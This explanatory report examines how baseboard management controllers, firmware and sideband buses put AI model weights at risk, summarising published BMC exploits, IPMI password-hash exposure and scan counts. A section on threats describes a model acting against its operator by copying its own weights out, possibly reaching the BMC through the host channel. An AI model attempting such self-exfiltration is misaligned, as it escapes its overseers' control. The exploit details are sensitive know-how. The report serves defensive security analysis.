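# Management controllers, firmware and sideband buses as risks to AI model weights

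## What are management controllers and sideband buses, and where do model weights sit beside them?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. They can use it to switch the server on or off, monitor its temperatures, see its screen, change its start-up settings and replace its firmware, the software that starts a chip or board and runs it below the operating system. Much of this works while the main processors are off. The BMC uses sideband buses for much of its work. These are low-speed links inside the server that carry monitoring and control signals, while faster connections carry the main data. Engineers call this arrangement out-of-band management because the control path bypasses the server's operating system.

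BMCs are standard in data centre servers, including those that run AI. AI servers also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they embody everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, enough computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights.

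Security teams tend to monitor the operating system and the main network more closely than the management controllers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes BMCs as often running outside traditional security monitoring, on third-party firmware. The resulting risk to the weights depends partly on where in the server they are.

### The path of the weights

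The DGX H100 is a useful example because NVIDIA has documented its parts in detail, though it is no longer the company's newest server. NVIDIA lists eight graphics processing units (GPUs) with a total of 640 GB of memory. These are the server's accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. Two Intel processors have another 2 TB of memory, and together with their operating system they are called the host. The server also has eight solid-state data drives totaling about 30 TB, eight network cards for traffic with other accelerator servers, and two more network cards for storage and ordinary administration.

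Weights usually start as files on a storage system elsewhere in the building. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, management and connections to the outside world. Weights from the storage zone enter a server through a network card and may be stored on its local drives. The host reads them into its own memory, then sends them over PCIe, the standard fast connection between a host and its attached devices, to the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM sits in the same package as the accelerator chip.

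When a company serves a finished model to users, that copying happens once. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights move into HBM when the service starts and stay there while it runs. The accelerators read them for every piece of output and never alter them. During training, however, the weights change constantly and the servers write frequent copies, called checkpoints, back to storage, so weights travel the path in both directions.

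Large models are also too big for a single machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, more than three times the accelerator memory of a DGX H100. Operators therefore split a model across many accelerators, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. These travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between accelerators, within a server or rack, and over networks such as InfiniBand between racks. According to Jain and colleagues, the networks between racks carry pieces of the model as well as intermediate results.

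Denneman (2026), in *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host*, puts current PCIe at 128 GB per second, counting both directions, and NVLink at 900 GB per second per GPU.

Model weights ought to be encrypted in storage. RAND asks for this on a best-effort basis even at its lowest security level, and from the next level up it also asks for encryption when weights move between machines. The DGX H100's data drives encrypt their own contents, which helps if someone steals a drive but not against software on a running server that has already unlocked the drives. Once the host loads the weights into its memory, they are normally unencrypted. Jain and colleagues describe the transfers over PCIe as unencrypted and the contents of HBM as plain numbers.

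The accelerator has to be able to read the model weights at some point, because it multiplies their actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI needs.

Confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data in use secret even from the machine's own administrator, closes some of these gaps, and how many depends on the hardware generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 in confidential mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves both HBM and NVLink unprotected. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can also encrypt NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Encryption slows PCIe transfers, however, and that paper measured about 10 GB per second over the encrypted path, a small fraction of what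 the connection can otherwise carry. Sources disagree on whether Blackwell also encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that it does, though no cloud provider then offered the chips in confidential mode for testing, while Jain and colleagues state that the hardware only controls who may read the memory.

Most AI services probably run without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues say so, and attribute this to the 10–20% extra delay it adds. They don't count deployments, and they are proposing a defence for servers that lack it, so their claim is better taken as an informed description than as a measurement. If they are right, the typical server has readable weights in host memory during loading, on PCIe during the transfer, and in accelerator memory while the service runs.

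Model weights can also be stored outside servers. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

### The management layer

The BMC takes no part in the steps above and, in normal operation, handles none of the model's data. *Lights Out*, Moore's set of slides on BMC security, describes the BMC as a complete second machine with its own processor, memory and flash chip for firmware, and usually its own copy of Linux and list of user accounts. The BMC runs on standby power, which is live whenever the server is plugged in, so it starts before the host and keeps running after the host shuts down, until the mains power is cut. The DGX H100, for example, has six power supplies and needs three to start. NVIDIA notes that with fewer than three working, only the BMC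 is available.

The BMC also has its own network connection, which on the DGX H100 is a 1 gigabit per second port. In NVIDIA's design for clusters of these machines, the BMCs connect to a separate management network, which links the BMCs and similar controllers in a data centre. This separation is partly a matter of choice, since Moore shows that many boards can instead let the BMC share the host's network card. The BMC then uses the same cable and switch port as the server and is subject to the same access rules, which were probably written with only the server in mind.

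An administrator can perform a wide range of tasks over this connection. For the newer DGX B300, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists managing user accounts and their privileges, configuring start-up settings and boot order, viewing an inventory of attached devices, reading sensors and event logs, capping power, and turning the whole system on and off. Firmware updates also use this connection.

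The BMC is one of many components in a server that have their own firmware. NVIDIA (2025), in its guide to updating the DGX B200, lists firmware versions for more than twenty kinds of component in one server, including the BMC, the system's start-up firmware, the PCIe switches and the retimers that refresh their signals, the programmable logic on the boards, the drives, the network cards, the power supplies, the GPUs and the NVLink switches. The list also includes a second management controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC, on the tray that holds the accelerators. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* mentions that restarting the BMC can also restart the HMC, which briefly delays the readings from that board. Lenovo, which sells servers built around NVIDIA's boards, notes in its instructions that updating the HMC automatically updates the firmware for the processor and the GPU as well. The HMC therefore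 has the closest connection of any management controller to the chips whose memory holds the weights, although supplying a GPU's firmware is different from reading its memory.

Some of the network cards are data processing units (DPUs), which have their own processors and operating system and can take over networking and storage work from the host. NVIDIA's DPU, BlueField, also has its own BMC, for which NVIDIA (2025) publishes a separate manual. According to NVIDIA's *Core Components*, two BlueField-3 cards connect the DGX B200 to the storage and management networks, operating in a mode that makes them behave as plain network cards. Weights loaded from central storage would therefore pass through a component that also contains part of the management layer.

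Systems that fill a whole rack have even more management controllers. NVIDIA's firmware list for the DGX GB200 includes bundles for the BMC and HMC in each compute tray, the BMC in each switch tray, and a controller in the power shelf.

Guo and Tomlinson explain that this firmware matters for security because it runs with high privileges beneath the operating system, can bypass many of the controls installed there, and survives reinstalling the system or replacing the disk.

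### The links between the parts

The controllers connect to the rest of the server over a mix of old and new links. A given machine has most, but not always all, of the links below. The speeds are rounded figures for common versions, before overhead.

| Link | What it is for | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|
| I2C and SMBus | Two-wire buses that connect many small chips: temperature sensors, fan controllers, the chips that identify memory modules. SMBus is a stricter variant of I2C for system management. | 0.1–1 Mbit/s |
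| PMBus | A set of commands for power supplies and voltage regulators, sent over SMBus. | 0.1–1 Mbit/s |
| PECI and APML | Intel's and AMD's links for reading a processor's temperature and some of its internal registers, and for setting power limits. | 0.1–2 Mbit/s |
| Serial console | A text connection to the host's start-up messages and command line. | 0.1 Mbit/s |
| JTAG | A test and debugging port that gives engineers low-level access to a chip. | 10–50 Mbit/s |
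| SPI | Connects a processor or controller to the flash chip that holds its firmware. | Tens to hundreds of Mbit/s |
| LPC and eSPI | Connect the BMC to the host's chipset. eSPI is the successor of LPC. | 130–260 Mbit/s |
| NC-SI | Lets the BMC send and receive network traffic through the host's network card. | 100 Mbit/s |
| MCTP | A common message format for management traffic between components, which can travel over SMBus, PCIe and other links. | That of the link beneath |
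| *For comparison:* BMC network port | Remote administration. | 1,000 Mbit/s |
| *For comparison:* PCIe to one GPU | The model's data. | About 500,000 Mbit/s each way |

Unlike the others, MCTP specifies messages but not the wires that carry them. According to Moore, a BMC can use it to query network cards, power supplies, GPUs and the backplane (the board that other boards plug into). A companion standard, PLDM, defines many of the messages, including those for firmware updates. NVIDIA distributes its DGX firmware as PLDM packages.

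Commands can cross the link between the BMC and the host's chipset in both directions. The link carries a channel called KCS, which software on the host can use to send the BMC management commands without using the network. According to Moore, the channel does not authenticate the host.

PCIe could move a terabyte of weights to a GPU in about 16 seconds. The BMC's network port would need a little over two hours at full speed, and NC-SI most of a day. An I2C bus at 0.4 Mbit/s would take nearly eight months, and a serial console about two and a half years. Real transfers would be slower, and these figures do not imply that any of these links has a path from accelerator memory. Slow links can still be a risk because they mostly carry control traffic, which is small. A firmware image is often only tens of megabytes, and an encryption key can be 32 bytes, which even the slowest link in the table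 can carry in a few thousandths of a second.

### Protocols, checks and catalogues

Administrators send commands to a BMC over the network using two standards, IPMI and Redfish. IPMI dates from 1998 and uses compact binary messages for tasks such as controlling power, setting the boot order and reading sensors. Redfish, introduced in 2015, handles the same tasks and more, but works like a modern web service, with encrypted connections and structured text. Many servers, including the DGX H100, accept both.

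Firmware signing is the usual defence against tampered updates. The vendor signs the firmware with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs or starts the code. A valid signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the code is free of flaws.

A root of trust is a small protected component that checks firmware before it runs, and whose own correctness has to be assumed. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as the start of a chain in which each piece of software verifies the next. The DGX B200 has separate roots of trust for the BMC, the system's start-up firmware and the accelerator tray, and these roots of trust have updatable firmware of their own.

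Attestation lets an outsider check a device through a signed report that proves the device's identity and shows which firmware it started with. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, the hardware measures each piece of software during start-up and signs the measurements with a key tied to its root of trust. The owner of the weights can then compare the measurements with the expected values and refuse to release the decryption key if they differ. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can forge the report.

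When researchers find a flaw, it normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. One number may cover a flaw in many manufacturers' products, which happens often with BMCs because several manufacturers build theirs on the same firmware.

Most entries also carry a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, where 9 or above counts as critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or account for what a particular server holds, so a BMC flaw gets the same basic score whether or not the server has a frontier model in memory.

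The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue once it has reliable evidence that somebody has used the flaw in an attack, and federal agencies must then fix it by a deadline. According to Moore, CISA added the first BMC flaw in June 2025. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited it, since attacks can go undetected.

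### Security levels and the two threats

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 work, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level to match each:

- SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1), such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most professionals who make an opportunistic attempt of moderate effort (OC2).
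- SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), including disgruntled employees and industrial spies.
- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), the kind that a top state can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions (OC5).

The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker attackers, so the top of the scale is the least certain part. RAND offered the levels as a guide rather than a standard for certification. They have become popular anyway, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) designs a facility around SL5.

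*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard for the highest security level, describes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that no company was near SL5. She thought most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was one person's estimate of things the companies don't publish, and it is now a year and a half old.

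That attacker is the first of two threats to the weights, a thief who wants a copy. The most serious such thief is a state. The thief may get in over the network, through a bribed employee or through tampered hardware, and succeeds by getting a usable copy out.

The other threat is a model that acts against its operator, for instance by trying to copy its own weights to a machine outside the operator's control. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat, and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents among a data centre's insiders. According to the draft standard, defences against states are likely to protect against much of this threat too, but the draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions. Thiergart doubts that containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but values it as a way to gain time.

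A thief has to get into the system, while a model already runs on its accelerators. That doesn't mean the model can read its own weights, because its access depends on the tools and permissions its operator has given it. If it can run code on the host, it may also be able to use the channel between the host and the BMC, depending on that code's privileges.

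## What does control of a management controller give over its server?

People often claim that whoever controls the BMC has full control of the server. An early example, Schneier on Security's *The Eavesdropping System in Your Computer* (2013), describes the BMC's control over the hardware as near complete and cites the IPMI specification for its "full access to system memory and I/O space". If that were true of every server, a thief who controlled the BMC could read model weights directly from the host's memory.

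A baseboard management controller (BMC) can restart its server, choose what it boots from and type at its console. On a server with ordinary settings, that is usually enough to take over the operating system. Reading the memory of a running server is much harder. Researchers have done it on HPE's controllers, looked for a way on Dell's and found none, and made partial progress on the ASPEED chips that several other manufacturers use.

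Control of the host can also give control of the BMC. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 white paper by three researchers at the security company Immunity, described control in both directions as the normal state of BMC deployments. An attacker with high privileges on a host could take over its BMC without a password, even if the BMC was fully patched. An attacker who found a vulnerable BMC, or had a login for one, could take over its host.

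### From the controller to the host

Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, studied Dell's BMC, the iDRAC, for the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The paper compares an attacker who runs code on an iDRAC to someone who has sneaked into the data centre, because both can use the server's keyboard and mouse and insert a disc. The BMC does this by imitating USB devices, so the host sees an ordinary keyboard and disc drive.

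None of this requires a flaw, since these are the features that administrators buy BMCs for. Manufacturers add many more of their own. Moore went through the IPMI commands of 19 vendors and listed 1,498 entries that affect the host in some way:

| What the commands reach | Entries |
|---|---|
| The host's console, virtual discs and power | 460 |
| Its firmware settings, firmware passwords and boot order | 405 |
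| Information about its state, such as crash dumps | 381 |
| Its chips, memory or start-up flash, more directly | 252 |

Many of these commands don't need an administrator's account. In nearly all the products Moore checked, IPMI's second-highest privilege level was enough to switch the host on or off and to choose its boot device. Most products registered the host's serial console at the lowest level an account can have. Moore cautions that these are the levels written in the firmware, and that what a device enforces has to be measured separately.

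Dell designed its servers so that, before any operating system loads, the host also runs start-up tools from virtual disks that the BMC supplies. An attacker who controls the BMC would control what is on those disks.

Taking over the operating system through the boot process requires a restart, which stops whatever the server is running. The operator of a busy AI server would probably notice the restart but might not find it suspicious, because restarts for maintenance are common.

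### NVIDIA's study of AMI firmware

NVIDIA's offensive security team, which looks for flaws by attacking systems, tested these powers. Tereshkin and Zabrocki (2023) presented the work in *Breaking BMC* at the DEF CON hacker conference. The team had been examining a piece of NVIDIA hardware whose BMC ran MegaRAC, a widely used firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI).

The team had no source code, so it worked backwards from the firmware image of a device. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, which are programs that put a flaw to use. These are the main kinds that NVIDIA describes:

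| Class of flaw | What the attacker must already have | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Login response time that depends on how much of a username is correct | Network access to the BMC | Reveals valid usernames |
| Encrypted passwords kept beside their own key | A BMC login | Gives away every account's password |
| Unchecked access to the memory of a BMC process | A BMC login | Changes hidden settings and runs the attacker's code |
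| Buffer overflow in the login code | Network access to the BMC | Runs the attacker's code without a login |
| Open access from the BMC to the host's start-up flash | Control of the BMC | Changes the host's start-up settings |

The buffer overflow was the most serious way in because it needed no account. The login code copied input of any length into a fixed-size space, so input that was too long could overwrite the program's instructions about what to do next.

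Modern systems have standard defences against this. They block code from running in memory meant for data, place check values that reveal an overwrite, load programs at unpredictable addresses, restrict where a program can jump, and confine each process so that a break-in doesn't spread. NVIDIA found none of these in the login code's environment, and says their absence made the exploit easy to write.

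Once the team controlled the BMC, it used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the host's boot parameters and get a command line on the operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which makes a host refuse unsigned start-up software, was off on that machine. NVIDIA points out that an attacker could have turned it off through the BMC anyway, unless a password protected the firmware settings.

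The team also found an interface that let the BMC read and write the host's start-up flash. They used it to edit the host's stored settings and disable Secure Boot. NVIDIA emphasises that the team tested this on real equipment. It mentions a firmware password as an obstacle to changing settings through the remote keyboard and screen, but doesn't discuss whether a password would have prevented the change to the flash.

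The test machine was an easy target in some respects because Secure Boot was off and the disk was unencrypted, but the team started with no access. According to Tereshkin and Zabrocki, the full attack used about a dozen bugs and ended with an implant in the server's flash that would survive a restart.

NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them and coordinated the fixes with the manufacturers that use its firmware. NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers without waiting for AMI's so that its customers could act sooner. NVIDIA gives no figures for how many servers received the patches. The patches leave the BMC's normal features in place, so someone with a stolen administrator password could still use the remote keyboard and change the boot order.

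### From the host to the controller

KCS, the local channel between host and BMC, doesn't authenticate the host, so BMC firmware has to decide what privileges to give commands that arrive there. According to Moore, companies including Dell, NVIDIA and Supermicro build on OpenBMC, an open-source firmware that treats these commands as coming from an administrator. Any program running as root, the unrestricted account on the host, can therefore create a BMC account or change a password. HPE's BMC, iLO, has its own channel with the same effect, which HPE offers as a feature.

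Operators can restrict this channel. OpenBMC has an optional filter that allows only approved commands, and Lenovo lets the administrator choose the privilege level. Moore notes that bare-metal cloud providers, which rent out whole servers, disable the channel. Their customers have root on the host, but the provider needs to keep control of the BMC.

For everyone else, an attacker with root on one host may also be able to reach the management network. The host and its BMC are one physical machine, so a firewall between their networks doesn't separate them, as Immunity's white paper pointed out in 2018 and Moore repeated in 2026.

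Some BMC chips gave the host even more direct access. *CVE-2019-6260* (Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw nicknamed Pantsdown in the AST2400 and AST2500, two BMC chips from ASPEED. The chips contain bridges, hardware links through which the host can read and write the BMC's memory. ASPEED included them partly so that developers could rescue a BMC with broken firmware, and several are on by default.

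An attacker needs root on the host, but no BMC account, to copy or replace the BMC's firmware while the BMC is running, change its working memory, or disable it until someone cuts the power. The discoverers found the problem in OpenBMC and in AMI's and Supermicro's firmware, on servers with x86 and IBM POWER processors. They said tampering would probably be hard to detect, because the BMC might not check its own firmware at start-up.

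Pantsdown was awkward to fix. Firmware can turn the bridges off, but the method varies by server model and can involve both the BMC's firmware and the host's. For one bridge, the obvious way to disable it blocked only writes, and blocking reads too disabled other functions the host might need. OpenBMC made the fix opt-in for each server maker, because the makers knew which of their designs relied on the bridges.

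In *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*, Supermicro acknowledged the flaw and said it was working with ASPEED on fixes. Tereshkin and Zabrocki cite a report published three years later by the firmware security company Eclypsium. Its title described servers made by Quanta as still vulnerable. Moore says affected parts continued to ship for years.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to ASPEED's newer AST2600. The discoverers had not looked at other chips. In slides for the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Moore lists only the two older chips as having the bridges on by default. In DEF CON slides from the same week, Moore adds the AST2600 and warns that the settings that close the bridges can be undone later.

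### Host memory

Many devices in a server can read and write the host's memory without involving its processors. This is called direct memory access (DMA), and network cards and drives use it routinely. A BMC with the same ability could read a running host's memory without a restart or a password, and the operating system might not detect it. According to Iooss's conference slides, an attacker could use this access to obtain disk encryption keys and insert code into the host, among other things.

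Modified firmware on HPE's iLO 4 can read and change the server's memory. In 2019, Czarny, Gazet and colleagues used this ability to reverse part of the damage done by NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, as described in *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*. NotPetya encrypts a disk's file index and leaves the key in the host's memory. The researchers installed modified firmware on the iLO, infected a Windows 10 server, read the key from its memory and changed the malware's code there so that it decrypted the index. Files that NotPetya had encrypted earlier, while Windows was running, stayed encrypted.

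The method was slow. Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* measured about 1 MB per second for reading and less for writing. At that rate, copying the 2 TB of host memory in a DGX H100 would take about 23 days. Synacktiv attributed part of the delay to its own simple firmware and expected that others could do better. Small secrets can still be read quickly, since Czarny and colleagues read the 32-byte key in about 0.3 seconds. Synacktiv also inserted a module into a running Linux system in under three minutes, and code running inside the operating system is not limited by the BMC's speed.

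The result doesn't carry over to every manufacturer. Iooss spent much of the 2019 paper looking for a similar path on a Dell PowerEdge R730 with an iDRAC 8. None of the virtual USB devices, the graphics chip, a programmable logic chip or a hidden PCIe device gave access to the host's memory. The one remaining lead was a small microcontroller on the PCIe link, whose firmware comes from the iDRAC. In the slides two months later, Iooss thought this chip could probably make DMA requests, but had not shown it. Iooss also warns that much of the paper may not apply to the iDRAC 9, which has a different processor.

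Moore's slides, however, mistakenly list this work as a case of reading host memory from a Dell controller. Synacktiv reports that Iooss told them of using the same memory tool through a flaw in an HPE iLO, which may explain the mistake.

Moore's own work in 2026 adds the ASPEED chips:

| Controller | Published result on host memory |
|---|---|
| HPE iLO 4 | Researchers have read and written it on real servers |
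| Dell iDRAC 8 | Iooss found no path |
| ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500 | DMA reaches only the lowest 4 GB |
| ASPEED AST2600 | The BMC can write to it over the eSPI link but can't read it; ordinary DMA is difficult |

Moore reports that HPE's own driver still allows full reading and writing, though this is described in the slides as proven only for iLO 4. HPE has since released at least two newer generations of iLO.

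The limits on the ASPEED chips matter a lot for theft. On a host with 2 TB of memory, 4 GB is about 0.2% of the total, and Moore says it contains few useful targets. A write-only path can't copy data out, but an attacker could use it to change the right part of memory and so change what the host does. Moore lists this as a possible way to run code on the host. The slides describe the ASPEED work as in progress.

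Outside researchers can't yet check all of these findings. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC, HPE iLO and Dell iDRAC, with technical details to follow as the vendors' disclosure periods end. In September 2026, the company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let attackers bypass the login or raise their privileges. Those flaws help an attacker control the BMC, which is a separate step from reading the host's memory.

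### What limits the controller

The main defence against DMA is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. Moore found that the IOMMU still applies to the ASPEED chips, so a BMC that can start a transfer may be unable to reach the targeted memory.

The IOMMU helps only if the host turns it on and configures it well. Moore warns that under some virtualisation software, the permitted regions include virtual machines' memory, which the BMC could then reach. The setting that enables the IOMMU is part of the host's firmware configuration, and Moore describes changing that configuration as a way for a BMC to bypass the IOMMU. An operator who relies on the IOMMU therefore has to protect the firmware settings too.

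A password on those settings is the obvious way to do that, and NVIDIA's study suggests that it would have blocked at least one way of disabling Secure Boot. But how much a password helps depends on whether the particular BMC can change it or write to the flash that stores the settings. Moore's list of vendor commands includes some that change firmware passwords, and NVIDIA's team changed the host's settings by writing to that flash.

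Disk encryption protects stored files from an attacker who restarts the server into a different system, but only if the server doesn't automatically unlock the drives for whatever system it starts. If the drives are unencrypted, someone with control of the BMC can boot a rescue system and copy them, a risk the security company Rapid7 described in 2013, according to Silicon UK's *Management Protocol Flaws Leave At Least 100k Servers Open For Hacking*. Encryption doesn't protect the files from an attacker who is already inside the running system.

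The attacker also has to gain control of the BMC first. Most of the 123 flaws that Moore confirmed in 2026 require a valid login, although TechSpot notes that attackers can often bypass the login by combining these flaws with others that don't require one.

An attacker who controls the BMC controls the server's power and start-up. It is reasonable to assume that they can also control the operating system, unless the operator has locked down the firmware settings and the boot process. Whether they can access memory depends on the controller and on the IOMMU. The published results all concern the host's own memory, and none of the researchers reports reading the memory of an accelerator, where the weights stay while a model is serving users.

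## How many controllers are exposed, and which have been attacked?

Attackers have to reach a BMC and get past its login before they can use it against its server. Two scans in 2026 each found around 40,000 controllers that answered IPMI requests from anywhere on the internet, and about 24,000 of those gave anyone who asked a value that helps in guessing a password. Far more controllers respond inside company networks. Criminals have used BMCs in ransomware attacks, and one implant could wipe a server's disks on command. None of the scans identifies a cluster belonging to a frontier AI laboratory.

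### A flaw that the specification requires

Much of the exposure comes from how IPMI 2.0, the 2004 version of the protocol, handles logins. A client sends a username and a random number. The BMC replies with its own random number and a keyed hash, a short code calculated from the session details with the account's password as the key. Calculating this code requires the password, so the client can check the code to confirm that it has reached the real BMC. The client then sends its own code to prove that it has the password too.

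The flaw is that the BMC sends its code before the client has proved anything. Moore points out that everything that goes into the code apart from the password is public. Anyone with a valid username can request the code, then guess passwords on their own hardware, billions of times, and check whether each guess produces the same code. The BMC receives one unfinished login and no wrong passwords, so this doesn't trigger alarms for repeated failed logins, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). The security researcher Dan Farmer published the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2013-4786, in 2013.

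Because of the same design, a BMC that supports IPMI 2.0 has to store passwords in a recoverable form, since it needs the password itself to calculate the code. Most computers keep only a one-way hash of each password, which a thief can't easily turn back into the original.

Vendors can't patch this without abandoning the protocol, because a BMC that withheld the code could not complete a standard IPMI 2.0 login. In *Data Domain*, a support notice for one of its storage products, Dell calls the problem inherent in the specification. It offers no patch and advises customers to turn off IPMI over the network. Administrators can switch off two other weaknesses in the settings, a mode with no authentication and logins with an empty username, both known since 2013.

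How much damage the flaw does depends on the password. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Lava, a data centre security company, estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Its test server took 32 seconds with HPE's eight-character factory passwords. A long random password makes the flaw nearly harmless, because trying every 16-character mix of letters and digits at the rate estimated for Supermicro's passwords would take tens of billions of years.

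Both manufacturers give each server a different factory password, which stops one leaked password from opening a whole fleet but doesn't prevent this kind of guessing. Lava recovered the passwords of two servers at a GPU cloud provider this way, without logging in. Supermicro agreed that the attack was plausible and said it would review its password policy for future hardware.

### The public counts

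Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman found about 100,000 exposed controllers in a 2013 census, the earliest large count that Moore cites, and judged roughly 40% of them vulnerable. That November, Rapid7 (2013) counted more than 35,000 exposed controllers from Supermicro alone.

Lava ran its scan on 6 May 2026 and published the results in July. It used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to find 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI. Of these, 24,650 gave out the password code. Lava judged that the passwords could be recovered from about a third of the captured codes using public wordlists or factory password formats. On 2,340 addresses, a common password matched the code for a named account such as "root". By a separate measure, 6,240 addresses had a weak password for an empty username.

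BTW Media cautions that Lava counted addresses, and that one address can serve several machines or change owners. Someone can find a matching password without logging in, so a match isn't itself a break-in.

Moore's August 2026 scan for runZero covered more kinds of device. Of the 170,869 addresses it started from, 126,151 answered. The scanner classified 83,659 as BMCs and 27,796 as decoys, which defenders set up to attract and study attackers. Most of the rest were serial console servers or devices it couldn't classify. It identified decoys by nine signs, such as an implausible number of open ports, and didn't test them further. More than one in five answers came from a decoy, so a scan that doesn't filter them out could overstate the exposure considerably.

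In this scan, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI. Of these, 24,129 gave out a password hash, 7,614 accepted a login with no username, and 697 completed a session with authentication turned off. Some hosts may be counted in more than one of these groups. The scan also found Redfish on 84,765 hosts, about twice as many as IPMI, so turning off IPMI would still leave many management interfaces on the internet.

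Lava's and runZero's results are close, but both relied on Shodan, so they are not fully independent. Compared with the 2013 census, they suggest that public IPMI exposure has fallen by half or more. The size of the drop is uncertain because the methods differ.

### Why the figures for one flaw range from 24,000 to 75,000

TechSpot, reporting on Moore's research, put the number of exposed BMCs vulnerable to CVE-2013-4786 at up to 75,000. That is three times the other estimates. Moore's slides also contain two sets of totals for the public internet, with no explanation of the difference:

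| Count | Hosts that answered IPMI | Hosts that gave out the code |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, public internet, May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| runZero, public internet, main results | 40,634 | 24,129 |
| runZero, public internet, summary table | 50,945 | 23,288 |
| runZero, corporate networks | 72,996 | 61,817 |

The 75,000 figure can't be a count of public hosts that gave out the code, because at most 50,945 answered IPMI. TechSpot quotes an email Moore sent before the talk, so the number may be an earlier estimate. It may also include every product whose design contains the flaw, even if the scanner got no code from it. The best figure for the public internet is about 24,000 hosts.

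Even that is probably a minimum, because some BMCs don't reply to usernames that don't exist, and a scanner that tries only common names would miss a vulnerable BMC with an unusual username. Moore's public scan captured 29,441 codes, but counting codes gives a higher number than counting hosts, because a BMC can give out one for each account.

TechSpot's other public figures are also higher than those in the slides. It reported critical flaws in 54% of more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, whereas Moore's summary table lists 82,455 BMCs, of which 28,532 (about 35%) are critical-risk.

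### Inside corporate networks

Moore ran the same tests on 130,448 management devices inside corporate networks, nearly all of them BMCs. Nearly 29% had at least one critical flaw, and 47% gave out the password code. Moore's slides describe the devices only as an anonymised private sample. They may well belong to runZero's customers, who may not be typical of companies.

Most of that 29% depends on runZero's new discoveries. Counting only the flaws known before the research, Moore estimates that an attacker could easily take over 8.3% of the internal devices without a login. Adding the new flaws raises this to 29.2%. On the public internet, the share rises from 2.0% to 22.9%. Outsiders can't fully check the higher figures until runZero publishes details of the new flaws.

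Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias, meaning that easily attacked devices don't last long on the internet. This explanation fits the older flaws. But Moore's public percentages include the decoys in the total. Without the decoys, the public rate with the new flaws would be about 29%, almost the same as the internal rate, as one would expect if attackers had not yet used the new flaws to remove the weakest devices.

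Controllers with factory passwords are also mostly on internal networks. Moore recovered these passwords for 694 HPE controllers in use at 84 organisations, and only six of those controllers were on the public internet. Nearly all of the 694 were iLO 4, an older generation, and 269 already ran the last firmware HPE released for it, so updating the firmware had not replaced the factory password. Moore found almost none among newer generations, but had searched only for all-digit passwords and warns against drawing conclusions from that result.

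The internal results are probably more relevant to the theft of model weights than the public ones. A frontier laboratory is unlikely to leave its BMCs open to the internet, but a thief who has already broken into one machine may be able to reach them from inside. It is unknown how closely a frontier laboratory resembles the companies in the sample.

The public scans can't fill that gap, because they reveal little about what each BMC is attached to. Moore tried to find the servers behind 87,735 controllers and succeeded for 2,758, or about 3%. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some of Lava's exposed systems were at large enterprises and cloud providers, but a cloud provider's server could be running almost anything.

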